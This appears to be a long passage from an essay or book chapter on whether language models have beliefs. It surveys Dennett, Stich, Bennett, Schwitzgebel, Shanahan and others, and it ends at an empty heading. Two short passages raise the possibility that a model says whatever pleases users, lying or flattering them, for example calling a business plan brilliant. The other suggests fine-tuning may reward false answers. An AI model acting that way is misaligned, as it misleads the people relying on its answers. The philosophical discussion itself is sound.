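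Like the rule for the squares, a description of someone's beliefs is far shorter than a description of their every movement, and it gets some of the movements wrong. Two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person's behaviour, each with its own exceptions. Dennett did not think there had to be a further fact that made one of them right.

He called this a milder realism, and it differs from the stronger kind mainly in hard cases. When people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, the strategy gives no stable answer about what they believe. A strong realist would say that they still have a definite set of beliefs, which the strategy can't reveal. Dennett held that there is no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe, although it is an objective fact that they are in this condition. If a chatbot says that a bridge opened in 1894 and then that it opened in 1907,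 Fodor could ask whether it has stored both sentences. Dennett could accept that there is nothing more to find out once we have described how it answers in different circumstances.

The view also makes the machinery inside a system less important. In one of Dennett's examples, two robots, Ruth and Sally, act just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's, while Sally's program uses different computations. From the intentional stance there is no difference between them, so both believe whatever Mary believes. Like interpretationism, some versions of dispositionalism make the conditions for having beliefs publicly observable, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes. Dennett allowed that there might be sentences in the head, and even expected some loose version of that theory to prove correct. But he thought it was a separate claim about how the brain produces the pattern,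 and that the pattern would be there even if the theory were false.

### Beliefs and opinions

Most of the evidence about what a chatbot believes consists of sentences, and Dennett was wary of using sentences as a guide to belief in general. In his essay *How to Change Your Mind*, he distinguished beliefs, which a mouse can have, from opinions, which require language. He later summarised an opinion as roughly a bet on the truth of a particular, formulated sentence. His example is the ancient philosopher Democritus, who had an elaborate theory of physics. Even if the theory was entirely false, Democritus still had a vast number of true beliefs about things like which house he lived in and what to look for in a good pair of sandals.

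The distinction between opinion and belief makes it easier to describe someone who sincerely accepts a sentence but acts as though it were false. We can say that his opinion conflicts with the beliefs that guide his actions.

Language can also make a state of mind look more definite than it is. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and gets the reply "Yes sir. How many?" People often have to put a vague conviction into precise words, and are then tempted to think the precise words were in their heads all along. Similarly, a chatbot that is asked for a year has to name a particular one to answer at all, so the precision of "1894" may come from the question.

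In this respect a chatbot is the reverse of a mouse. It produces an enormous number of sentences and does very little else unless someone connects it to tools. It isn't clear, though, that it could have opinions without beliefs. Democritus held his opinions against a background of ordinary beliefs about his house and his sandals, and anything that bets on a sentence may need some background of that kind.

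### The boy at the lemonade stand

The rationality assumption causes the most trouble when people contradict themselves. We normally assume that people have reasonable beliefs and that they say what they believe. If someone asserts two things that can't both be true, we have to give up one of these assumptions. Dennett concludes that such a case has no coherent description from the intentional stance.

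Dennett did not think that brain science would help. If a theory of the brain predicted which sentences the man would accept, the states it identified might be his beliefs or mere "assent-inducers", and we could decide which only by considering how reasonable the sentences were as a set. He also did not want to build a permitted amount of inconsistency into the idea of belief. Poor chess players who make three illegal moves in an average game without noticing are playing ordinary chess badly, not a variant that allows three illegal moves.

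Stich, who later argued with other philosophers that small networks have no separate beliefs, thought that Dennett had misdescribed how people respond when a prediction fails. According to Dennett, we first look for an unexpected belief or desire, and question the person's rationality only later. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011), Stich imagines that a neighbourhood boy sells him lemonade and gives him two cents too little change. On Dennett's account, Stich would first wonder whether the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Stich says his first thought is that the boy isn't yet very good at sums. This explanation is coherent, and psychologists who study mistakes in reasoning often offer similar ones.

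Another of Stich's examples involves two factory workers after an explosion. Oscar, a safety engineer, had data that logically implied an equation any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger. But nobody could have derived it at the time, because the derivation required a theorem that a mathematician proved six months after the explosion. Otto had memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if the red light flashed. He says he saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order an evacuation. We excuse Oscar and find Otto's story incredible, although both failed to draw a conclusion from what they believed. Stich thinks this is because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake ourselves. In his view, we measure other people against ourselves and don't need an ideal.

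Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* that being rational does not mean believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, and that the intentional stance still accounts for most of what happens at the lemonade stand. When the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to look surprised, apologise and hand over two cents, because we take him to believe that he gave the right change and to want to be honest. But the stance does not supply a belief that explains the mistake itself. The boy might have thought he was handing over a different sum, or he might have got the subtraction wrong, and there may be no good reason to prefer one explanation to another. To explain the mistake, we have to leave the intentional stance and look at how his mind works.

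This seems right about the boy, but it gives up some of the original claim. If we can assign beliefs to someone who is bad at sums, we are assuming that he is rational enough, and we have to learn from experience how rational that is. Dennett came close to accepting this in a passage that Stich quotes. He grants that people correct their interpretations using what they have learned about human nature, and insists only that all such knowledge rests on a framework of rationality.

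The disagreement matters more for language models than for boys. If we interpret others by comparing them with ourselves, a system that makes unfamiliar mistakes will be hard to interpret even if it makes few of them. Someone who answered a difficult question correctly and then failed on a paraphrase of it would seem to us more like Otto than Oscar. Stich's approach therefore gives a stronger reason to doubt that language models have beliefs, whereas on Dennett's it is enough that the predictions mostly succeed.

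Stich also questions whether evolution favours true beliefs. An animal that falls ill after eating one kind of food may do well to avoid all similar foods, even if most of them are harmless. Chatbots raise a parallel worry, because fine-tuning rewards answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes rate false answers highly.

### Prediction without rationality

Fodor and Lepore make a different argument against the rationality assumption in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* They argue that predicting a creature requires only that it be reliable. Suppose a creature that believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, goes on to believe *q* 87% of the time. We could use that pattern to predict its beliefs even though it isn't perfectly rational.

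Some successful predictions depend on people being irrational. A chess player may know that her opponent always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. She can set a trap without knowing what is wrong with how he plans his moves. We can also predict that the Moon will look larger to our friends when it is near the horizon, without having to show that it is reasonable for it to look that way. According to Fodor and Lepore, if one mental state reliably leads to another, we can predict the second from the first whether or not the step between them is rational.

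They also consider the reply that a system of mostly false or incoherent states wouldn't deserve the name "belief". In that case, they say, perhaps people have "shmeliefs", which are exactly like beliefs except that their definition doesn't require them to be mostly true. It would be very hard to tell which we had, and it is not obvious why anyone should care.

A defender of Dennett could answer that the trap works only because the opponent is otherwise trying to win. If he moved his pieces at random, baiting him would be pointless. Fodor and Lepore anticipate the suggestion that predictions of irrational behaviour need a background of rationality, and say that it still requires an argument. The knight fork seems to support the suggestion to some extent, since the player predicts that his opponent will make a mistake in pursuing a goal. But the Moon example doesn't fit so well, because the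 illusion isn't part of any plan.

### Thermostats and lecterns

Dennett's account has often seemed to count too many things as believers. One can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler when the room is warm enough by saying that it wants the room to be at a certain temperature and believes the room has reached it. Dennett was willing to credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, though hardly with beliefs about heat, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. He imagined giving it an eye that can spot people shivering, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December will be cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do and makes it more plausible that its states are about the temperature of this room. He thought there was no single moment in this process at which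 real belief begins.

Dennett excluded some things, such as the lectern in a lecture hall, because we learn nothing new by treating them as believers. We could predict that the lectern will stay put by saying it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that thermostats should count as intentional systems. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he compared calling a thermostat intentional to counting 1 as a number. Starting the numbers at 2 just to convince sceptics that numbers are useful would interfere with number theory. He also suspected that a system could have some beliefs without having goals, and that Dennett required too complete a set of mental states.

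Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter rule. His unity condition lets us explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so brings together episodes that no simpler description would unite. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so talk of what the creature wants or thinks adds nothing. Another animal might get its food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. In each of these situations, or in others like it, the animal can do something to get food, and its movements would tend to get it. We can't describe this pattern without mentioning food-getting, so we may say that the animal wants food and thinks that what it is doing will get it some.

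Things can meet Bennett's condition to different degrees, but he thinks some don't meet it at all, and the thermostat, with its single kind of input and output, is a good candidate. The condition also helps settle what a creature believes. If a monkey's cry always leads its companions to climb trees, we have no reason to think the monkey wants anything more than for them to climb. To show that it wants them to believe there is a leopard nearby, we would need to see it cry out in situations where they could use that information in different ways.

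This improves on the intentional stance as Dennett usually presented it. It explains why people resist saying that a thermostat has beliefs, and it doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. It also gives a reason to be careful about attributing beliefs to computers that do only one thing, such as the chess program that people say "thinks" it should get its queen out early.

### Do language models act?

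Recent work on language models has developed this view into something closer to a test. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, sets out one version. An explanation is better if it is simpler and if it is more accurate about what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose a woman buys a cup of coffee. We could explain this through the biology of her cells, but that explanation would be much more complex and not accurate enough to make up for it. A better explanation is that she wanted coffee and believed that buying a cup was the best way to get it. From this we can also infer what she would probably have done if the café had been closed.

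The same comparison can count against assigning a belief. Suppose a chatbot says yes when users ask whether a bridge opened before 1900, and also when they ask whether it opened in the twentieth century. If the chatbot says yes to nearly every question of this form, that rule predicts both answers, and we gain nothing by assigning it a belief about the bridge and then trying to explain away one of the answers. The chatbot would then resemble Bennett's sea creature. But if it consistently gives 1894 when people ask in different ways, works out the bridge's age correctly and leaves the bridge off a list of twentieth-century structures, then assigning it the belief that the bridge opened in 1894 lets us predict answers that otherwise have little in common. Smolin and Wilder's predictive test applies a similar comparison to a model's answers and choices.

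An interpretationist also needs behaviour that serves goals, which is harder to find in a system that only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some systems do have bodies. For example, Google's PaLM-E connected a language model to a robot arm that could fetch a bag of crisps on request. More importantly, they think producing text is a rich enough kind of action. If someone's whole life took place through written messages, we would have no doubt that they had beliefs and desires.

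Goldstein and Levinstein's first evidence of planning comes from experiments by Mei and colleagues, who had chatbots play games that economists use to study cooperation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT offered more if it had previously played the person who receives the offer. Goldstein and Levinstein take such results to suggest that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. The evidence is fairly weak, because a player learns nothing new about the rules by playing the other part, so it isn't obvious that a rational agent would change its offer.

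Coding agents are a better example. They break a large task into smaller ones, write and correct code across many files, and run tests. They often write out a plan, follow it, and try something else if it fails. If such an agent believes a certain file is causing an error, we can predict that it will open the file, and will search for it if someone has moved it, much as the mouse takes a fifth step when someone moves the bar. The agent's commands vary widely, but they have in common that they would help to get the program working, which looks like the sort of unity Bennett had in mind.

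One complication Goldstein and Levinstein mention is that a coding agent's goals come from the user's instructions. Similarly, in *AI Wellbeing*, one language agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. But it is hard to see why a goal's origin should matter to an interpretationist. Dennett explicitly set aside the origins of the chess computer, and employees pursue goals their employers gave them. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that current agents start each session with no lasting memory, so they don't accumulate beliefs as people do. That limits how long their beliefs last, but a person who forgot everything overnight would still have beliefs during the day. Developers can also let an agent save notes and read them in its next session.

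A more serious complication for the view is that an AI system's apparent goals may not reflect a consistent set of desires. Raphaël Millière has argued that current fine-tuning methods create shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Pre-training, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions all influence what the system does, and there may be no clear order of priority among them. Since we work out what an agent believes partly from what it wants, as with the man under the tree, uncertainty about its desires makes its beliefs uncertain too.

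### Stable enough to interpret?

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the greatest threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that models are sensitive to wording, as paraphrase tests also show. This sensitivity makes it hard to see a model as pursuing any one goal by various means.

One reply is that each conversation involves a different agent. An instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while another instance with the same weights is writing a poem. Each may be easy to understand separately. This fits Dennett's approach, which lets the interpreter look for patterns wherever they can be found. But a short conversation contains little behaviour to find a pattern in. A rule for the dots in a picture is shorter than a list of the dots only if there are enough dots, and assigning beliefs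 and desires to an instance that has written three sentences may be no simpler than repeating the sentences. The reply also doesn't help when a model contradicts itself within a single conversation.

The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. The variation would then be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. This is possible, but almost any answer might please someone, so the explanation risks making the model too much like the lectern unless it predicts in advance which answer the model will give. That is easier with a user who clearly wants to hear that their business plan is brilliant than with two users who just want to know when a bridge opened. And if a model says whatever will please, we can't learn what it believes from its words, and would need evidence from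 its choices or internal states. Philosophers who favour fragmentation would instead say that one system can have several bodies of belief, each guiding it in different situations.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open. They suggest testing whether a model's strategies in games stay the same when researchers change the prompts, which would show whether it forms coherent plans. They think representationalists will reach a verdict more easily, because we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but complete access to their internal workings. An interpretationist, however, can reach different verdicts about different parts of a model's behaviour. It may be true that a coding agent believes a file is missing, because that belief predicts a long series of its actions, while there is no fact about when the same model believes the bridge opened.

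## The view that beliefs are dispositions

Like Dennett, dispositionalists think we can find out what a system believes without looking inside it, but their definition of belief doesn't mention an interpreter. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain conditions. For example, salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits dry in a cupboard. On this view, standing beliefs are similar. Even while Eve is doing her taxes, she believes that birds are cute because of how she would act, and perhaps feel, if the subject came up.

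Robert Stalnaker gave a well-known definition in 1984, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes. In slightly simpler words:

X believes that p if and only if X is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy X's desires if p and X's other beliefs were true.

Sydney wants a beer and is disposed to go to the fridge. Going there would get her a beer if there were one inside, so her disposition fits the belief that there is one. Stalnaker defines desire similarly, as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to bring about the desired thing if one's beliefs were true. Because belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, a dispositionalist has to work out a system's beliefs and desires together, as Dennett's interpreter does.

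The definition gives an odd result for mathematics. Since 17 × 24 = 408 is true in every possible world, assuming it along with Sydney's other beliefs doesn't change which actions suit them. If her actions suit those beliefs, she therefore counts as believing that 17 × 24 = 408, even if she has never worked it out. To avoid this, the definition would have to include more specific dispositions, such as answering "408" when someone asks what 17 × 24 is.

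### Dispositions to think and feel

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, offers a broader version. Suppose Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. He has behavioural dispositions, such as to say so if someone asks and to look there when he wants a beer. He also has cognitive dispositions, such as to conclude that there is beer in the house. And he has phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as to feel surprised, and not merely look surprised, if he opens the fridge and finds no beer.

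Together these form what Schwitzgebel calls a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people would associate with the belief. To believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough, and in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Nobody could list all the dispositions in a stereotype, but people can extend the list when they need to, even for a belief they have never thought about, such as that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard.

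People don't always do what they are disposed to do. Joe may be too stingy to offer his guest a beer, or even to admit that he has any. This doesn't count against his believing that there is beer in his fridge, because his stinginess excuses it. There have to be limits on excuses, or we could defend any claim about what anyone believes. Schwitzgebel doesn't think there is a rule for telling good excuses from bad ones, but it helps to ask whether the exception is confined to special circumstances. When the guest leaves, Joe goes back to acting like someone who believes he has beer. A chatbot asked to play a flat-earther has an excuse for calling the earth flat, but a chatbot that gives different dates in reply to two plain questions about a bridge has no obvious excuse.

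### Beliefs as personality traits

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), Schwitzgebel compares having a belief to having a personality trait. An extravert enjoys parties, talks a lot and likes meeting new people. Something in her brain explains these tendencies, but she would be just as extraverted with a different sort of brain that made her act and feel the same way. It would be strange to say that someone with all these tendencies might not really be an extravert.

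Schwitzgebel holds a view of belief he calls superficialism, according to which what someone believes depends entirely on facts at the surface, not on the machinery that produces them. Dennett's view is superficialist too. The main difference is that Dennett's surface consists of behaviour and its circumstances, while Schwitzgebel's also includes conscious experience and reasoning. Schwitzgebel calls his version liberal because it treats all of these as equally important.

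Schwitzgebel supports superficialism by imagining that a future brain scanner finds a sentence in Andi's belief box that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". But Andi would say that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. No special circumstance, such as a wish to deceive, accounts for these responses. It seems clear that she doesn't believe giraffes are born six feet tall. Fodor could reply that the sentence isn't really in her belief box, because it plays no role in her thinking. That is a fair reply, but it makes the sentence's effects, and not just its presence, part of what it is to believe something.

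The view also easily accounts for the endless beliefs about the number of planets. The stereotypes for believing that there are eight planets and that there is one fewer than nine overlap almost completely, since either belief would lead someone to look for the missing planet on a chart that showed only seven. A belief ascription describes a person less well as its wording gets further from anything they would say or readily agree to. So we don't need to draw a line between stored and derived beliefs.

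### Between believing and not believing

Personality traits come in degrees, and people can have some parts of a trait without the others. Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of beliefs, and he uses this to answer his question about people who sincerely say one thing but act as though they believe another. One of his examples is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet her black students never look bright to her on the first day of term. She is more surprised when one of them makes a good point than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading.

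Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is somewhere between believing that the races are equally intelligent and not believing it, so neither description is quite right. He compares her to a computer that is reliable except just after a print job. It is fine to call the computer stable if his son wants to play games on it during a flight, but not if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Similarly, we could say that Juliet has the belief if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but we should give a different answer to a black student who is deciding whether to take her class.

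Other philosophers have tried to give a definite answer. Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman hold that belief goes with considered judgement, so Juliet does believe in equality. Gendler calls the automatic reactions "aliefs" and thinks they don't respond to evidence as beliefs do. Schwitzgebel objects that they often do, as when someone starts using a new car park and immediately walks the right way after work. Darrell Rowbottom thinks people like Juliet change their beliefs from one situation to another, but that leaves it unclear what she believes while mowing the lawn. Another option is that she believes both things. Schwitzgebel thinks this is impossible, because nobody could closely match both stereotypes at once, and that saying so adds only confusion to a full description of how she acts and reacts.

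Being in between is also different from being unsure. Geraldine sincerely tells a friend over lunch that her teenage son doesn't smoke marijuana. When he comes home at night with bloodshot eyes, she sees through his denials. A credence of 0.6 would make her hesitant on both occasions, but she is confident each time. A chatbot that always answers "probably 1894, but I'm not certain" likewise differs from one that confidently gives 1894 to some users and 1907 to others.

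Dennett and Schwitzgebel agree that there need not be a hidden fact about what such people really believe. But Dennett's interpreter starts from an ideally rational agent and so can't describe them coherently. Schwitzgebel can describe Juliet fully by listing her dispositions, though he can't give a simple "yes" or "no" about whether she has the belief. His stereotypes also include reactions that reason doesn't require, such as disappointment at losing something one had counted on. Still, Schwitzgebel notes that Dennett too allows people's behaviour to fit a pattern only in part, so the difference is smaller than it first appears.

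### Do dispositions explain behaviour?

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue in *Against dispositionalism* that listing dispositions doesn't explain behavior. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and they say a disposition to act likewise produces an action only when a mental event occurs, such as the activation of a representation. If dispositionalists say that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, they have to say what that is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum doubt that any particular kind of brain state corresponds to a given belief, which leaves stored representations as the natural candidate.

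They support this with experiments. People sort a pack of cards faster and with fewer mistakes when told to make a pile of the spades and clubs than when told to make a pile of the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference, because the second instruction contains negations, which take extra work to process. A dispositionalist can report the difference but still needs to explain it.

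In another experiment, from 1959, people spent a long time turning knobs for no purpose. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Afterwards, those paid $1 rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that they thought of themselves as good people, couldn't justify lying for a dollar, and unconsciously resolved the conflict by deciding that the task had been fun, so they hadn't lied. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that a science of belief needs stored states that interact like this and may surprise the person who has them.

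They also suggest that in-between cases may arise because a mind keeps its beliefs in separate stores, so that Juliet has one belief that guides what she says and a contrary one that guides her quick reactions. And they think researchers can test which beliefs about the planets someone has stored, because people should, other things being equal, confirm a stored belief faster than one they have to infer. They admit that speed isn't a perfect guide, since it can take longer to recall an old password than to work out that there are more atoms in the universe than there have been presidents called Bush.

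In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel replies mainly that research of this kind tells us about human beings, or perhaps mammals, whereas an account of belief should also apply to minds with a different structure. He imagines an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, refuses to buy a pair and thinks less of anyone who wears them. It has all the thoughts and feelings of someone who finds them hideous. Most of us would say the alien believes they are hideous before we knew anything about its internal structure. If someone insisted on a different word for the alien's state, we would soon want a third word for what we share with the alien, and that third word would be more useful. Saying that someone acted because of a belief doesn't show that beliefs are stored items, since people also correctly say that a glass broke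 because it was fragile.

This reply seems right about the definition of belief. If someone admitted to lying for a dollar and still thought the task was dull, we would hardly conclude that they had no beliefs. So the way human beliefs change under pressure can't be part of what makes something a belief. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right that psychologists want to know why people have the dispositions they do. Superficialism isn't meant to explain that, so the two projects are compatible. In a 2016 blog post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel said he would abandon dispositionalism if researchers found the structure people have when they believe that their daughter is at school. Given what he says about aliens, he wouldn't have to, because the discovery would explain how humans believe such things, and aliens might still do it differently.

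In his lecture slides *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, Ludwig suggests that language models are a real version of the alien. He argues that models confidently assert that Paris is the capital of France and draw inferences from it, yet have no separate representation of that fact. Representationalists must therefore either deny that models have beliefs despite this behavior, or accept that belief doesn't need stored representations. Researchers have since found signs that models do represent some facts separately, which weakens the argument. The argument also assumes that models have the right dispositions, which one has to check for each belief.

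### Belief without consciousness

Language models raise a special difficulty for Schwitzgebel's view, because some of the dispositions that make up belief on his account involve conscious experience. He expects disagreement about whether AI systems are conscious to last a long time, and people will want to talk about what these systems are likely to do in the meantime. He therefore introduces "belief*", which requires a believer's behavioural dispositions and any cognitive dispositions that can be described in terms of behaviour, but not conscious experience.

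Schwitzgebel gives five conditions under which a language model has a belief* that P:

- It consistently outputs P, or something similar, when someone asks about P directly.
- It frequently outputs P, or text that fits with P, when P is relevant to another topic.
- It rarely denies P or claims not to know, and rarely denies what plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*.
- When P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is writing, it commonly outputs Q or becomes readier to do so later.
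- These tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

Suppose P is that Paris is the capital of France. To meet the first condition, a model has to answer "Paris" however the user words the question. To meet the second, it should suggest going to Paris when someone asks for help planning a visit to the French parliament. The third would count against a model that named Paris in one conversation and said in another that it didn't know the capital. The fourth requires inference. If a user says her sister works at the Japanese embassy in France and asks where she probably lives, the model should combine P with its information about embassies and answer "Paris".

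The last condition allows for changes of mind. If a user merely insists that the capital is Nice, the model should keep its answer. But if the user pastes in a credible news report that the government has moved the capital to Lyon, the model can change its answer without casting doubt on its earlier belief*. Schwitzgebel thinks language models do well on widely known facts like this one. He doesn't ask for perfection, since people are inconsistent too, and he thinks the description only needs to be good enough for the purpose at hand.

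Schwitzgebel's example of a failure comes from March 2025, when he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, explaining that manganese is number 25, so the element must be number 27, "which is iron". It then listed iron as number 26 and cobalt as number 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Cobalt is correct, but the model had given both answers in a single reply. On other occasions it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Schwitzgebel concludes that it probably had no belief* about which element was in that position. It could still have had a belief* that manganese is number 25, which it used correctly.

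That result applies to one model at one time, and Anthropic has since released much more capable ones. Judging by their general ability, current models should have little trouble with this question, particularly if they work through the sequence before answering. We therefore can't infer from the example how often models contradict themselves now. A correct answer from a newer model wouldn't establish a belief* either, because to meet the conditions the model must do well across many questions and keep its answer under challenge.

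Robots will make it harder to avoid talking about belief. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that goes to the second drawer for a patient's pills after someone has moved them. It searches the drawer, asks whether anybody has moved them and calls for help. The natural explanation is that it thought the pills were still there. He expects that people will find the asterisk a nuisance and eventually drop it, and that the meaning of "belief" will then have changed. Those who still care whether the robot is conscious will need to ask in other words.

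### Agents with written memories

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply both kinds of dispositionalism to AI in *AI Wellbeing*. They call versions that leave out dispositions to have conscious experiences narrow, such as Stalnaker's, and those that include them wide, such as Schwitzgebel's. Their main examples are characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 using GPT-3.5, now well out of date. Each character has a written backstory and a file called a memory stream, where the software records what the character observes. The language model rates how important the memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day.

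The character planning the Valentine's Day party met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like, then used their suggestions in its plans. These actions would tend to produce a successful party if what was in its memory stream were true, as Stalnaker's definition requires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs on every viable narrow theory. They add that on some of these theories much simpler systems also have beliefs, such as a program that has learned by trial and error to respond to changes in ways that further its goals. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that a thermostat has beliefs may think that narrow dispositionalism therefore attributes beliefs to too many things.

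They suggest that the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory stream with the same content. They add that such agents fit Fodor's theory, with English as their language of thought. But an agent can have the sentence without the matching disposition, because the software selects which memories to give the model. If the stream contains "The party starts at five" but the software never retrieves that line, the agent might plan to arrive at seven. A dispositionalist should then say that the agent doesn't believe, or only partly believes, that the party starts at five. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum prefer a theory that takes its account of belief from the science of human minds. On that theory, even a reliable agent might not have beliefs, because it works so differently from a person.

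On wide dispositionalism, an agent without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer, however closely its behaviour matched a believer's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires experience. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs without being sure they were conscious. Schwitzgebel includes experience because we care about other people's inner lives as well as their behaviour. For example, we want to know what a friend privately thinks of a new boyfriend, not only what she will say about him. This is a good reason not to ascribe a belief to someone whose private thoughts contradict their words, but a weaker reason to withhold belief from a system that has no private thoughts. Schwitzgebel also has no strong objection to a version of superficialism that considers only behaviour.

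## The case that language models have no beliefs

Representationalists, interpretationists and dispositionalists can all allow that language models might have beliefs, depending on what researchers find inside them or how they behave. Some philosophers and computer scientists think language models don't have beliefs, or that it is misleading to say they do. Their reasons are quite different, and some apply only to certain kinds of model.

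### Which words come next

Suppose a user gives a language model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong". *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) argues that, in an important sense, the user has asked which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of public text, rather than who first walked on the Moon.

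Similarly, a model will probably complete "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". To a reader, Armstrong's walk is a fact about the real world, Frodo's return is a fact about an imaginary one, and "little star" is how the rhyme goes. But the model produces a likely sequence of words in all three cases.

Shanahan argues that even if a model knows which words usually follow which, this is not knowledge of the world. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, someone can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that they know that twinkle twinkle little.

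This part of the argument is about what Shanahan calls the bare-bones model, the network on its own. He accepts that it contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. A chatbot is a larger system, with software that manages the conversation. Shanahan thinks it makes sense to ask whether that system has beliefs, but for a simple chatbot his answer is still no. He compares it with a person, Bob, who tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob knows that Alice is asking and roughly what she wants to find out. If she doubts him, he can look in a book, ask someone who knows the region or debate it with her. A chatbot that only produces text has no comparable way to check its words against the world.

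Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that his claim that models do not literally have beliefs is about how to use the word "belief". He was replying to the many readers who took him to mean that models can't have beliefs because they are nothing but next-token predictors. He means that it is not always appropriate to talk of belief when a model outputs a sentence, even if it would be appropriate when a person says the same thing. He thinks the word applies most naturally to people and other animals, who find things out and change what they do as a result. For example, a person who is asked whether the pot over there is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't.

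This makes the argument a matter of degree. The bare-bones model is furthest from the word's ordinary use, because it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot is a little closer, followed by systems that can also take in images, systems that can fetch web pages or run code, and finally those that control a robot or a character in a simulated world. Shanahan thinks the need for caution gradually lessens across this range. He was stricter in 2022, when he urged just as much caution about robots that use language models as about chatbots, partly because the models inside them had learned language only from text.

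The original argument also has a gap, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. It draws a conclusion about how a system achieves its goal from the goal alone. Evolution favours whatever helps creatures pass on their genes, whether or not that involves tracking the truth. Yet humans track the truth in at least some areas, as a by-product. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

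This reply shows only that models could track the truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any do. But Shanahan claimed in 2022 that the mechanisms inside a bare-bones model cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth, and that now looks wrong. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports that the internal states of large models distinguish true statements from false ones quite well, and that altering those states reliably changes what the models do. These findings don't settle whether such states are beliefs.

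*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a more extreme version of the argument. It argues that because models are trained from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs they have must be about the statistical relations between tokens. A model could then have beliefs about the word "Burundi" but not about Burundi. This seems to repeat the mistake that Herrmann and Levinstein identified. Researchers trained Othello-GPT only to predict moves, but they found states in it that tracked the squares of the board.

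In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reject the claim that language models just predict the next word. They argue that the most basic description of a model would be that it just multiplies numbers. We say that it predicts words because its developers trained it to do that. But developers then train it further to answer questions or give advice, so by the same reasoning we should say that it does those things too. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer started selling it to children and improving it for them, with new colours and moulds. WD-40, by contrast, is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its manufacturer has not developed it for that purpose.

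They add that next-token prediction explains too little. Suppose one model can name baseball pitchers of the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg, while another answers baking questions well and baseball questions badly. Both predict tokens, so we can explain the difference only by mentioning what each has learned. This doesn't show that a model believes its answers, but it does mean that we can't settle whether it does by pointing out that it produces one token at a time.

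### Libraries and new names

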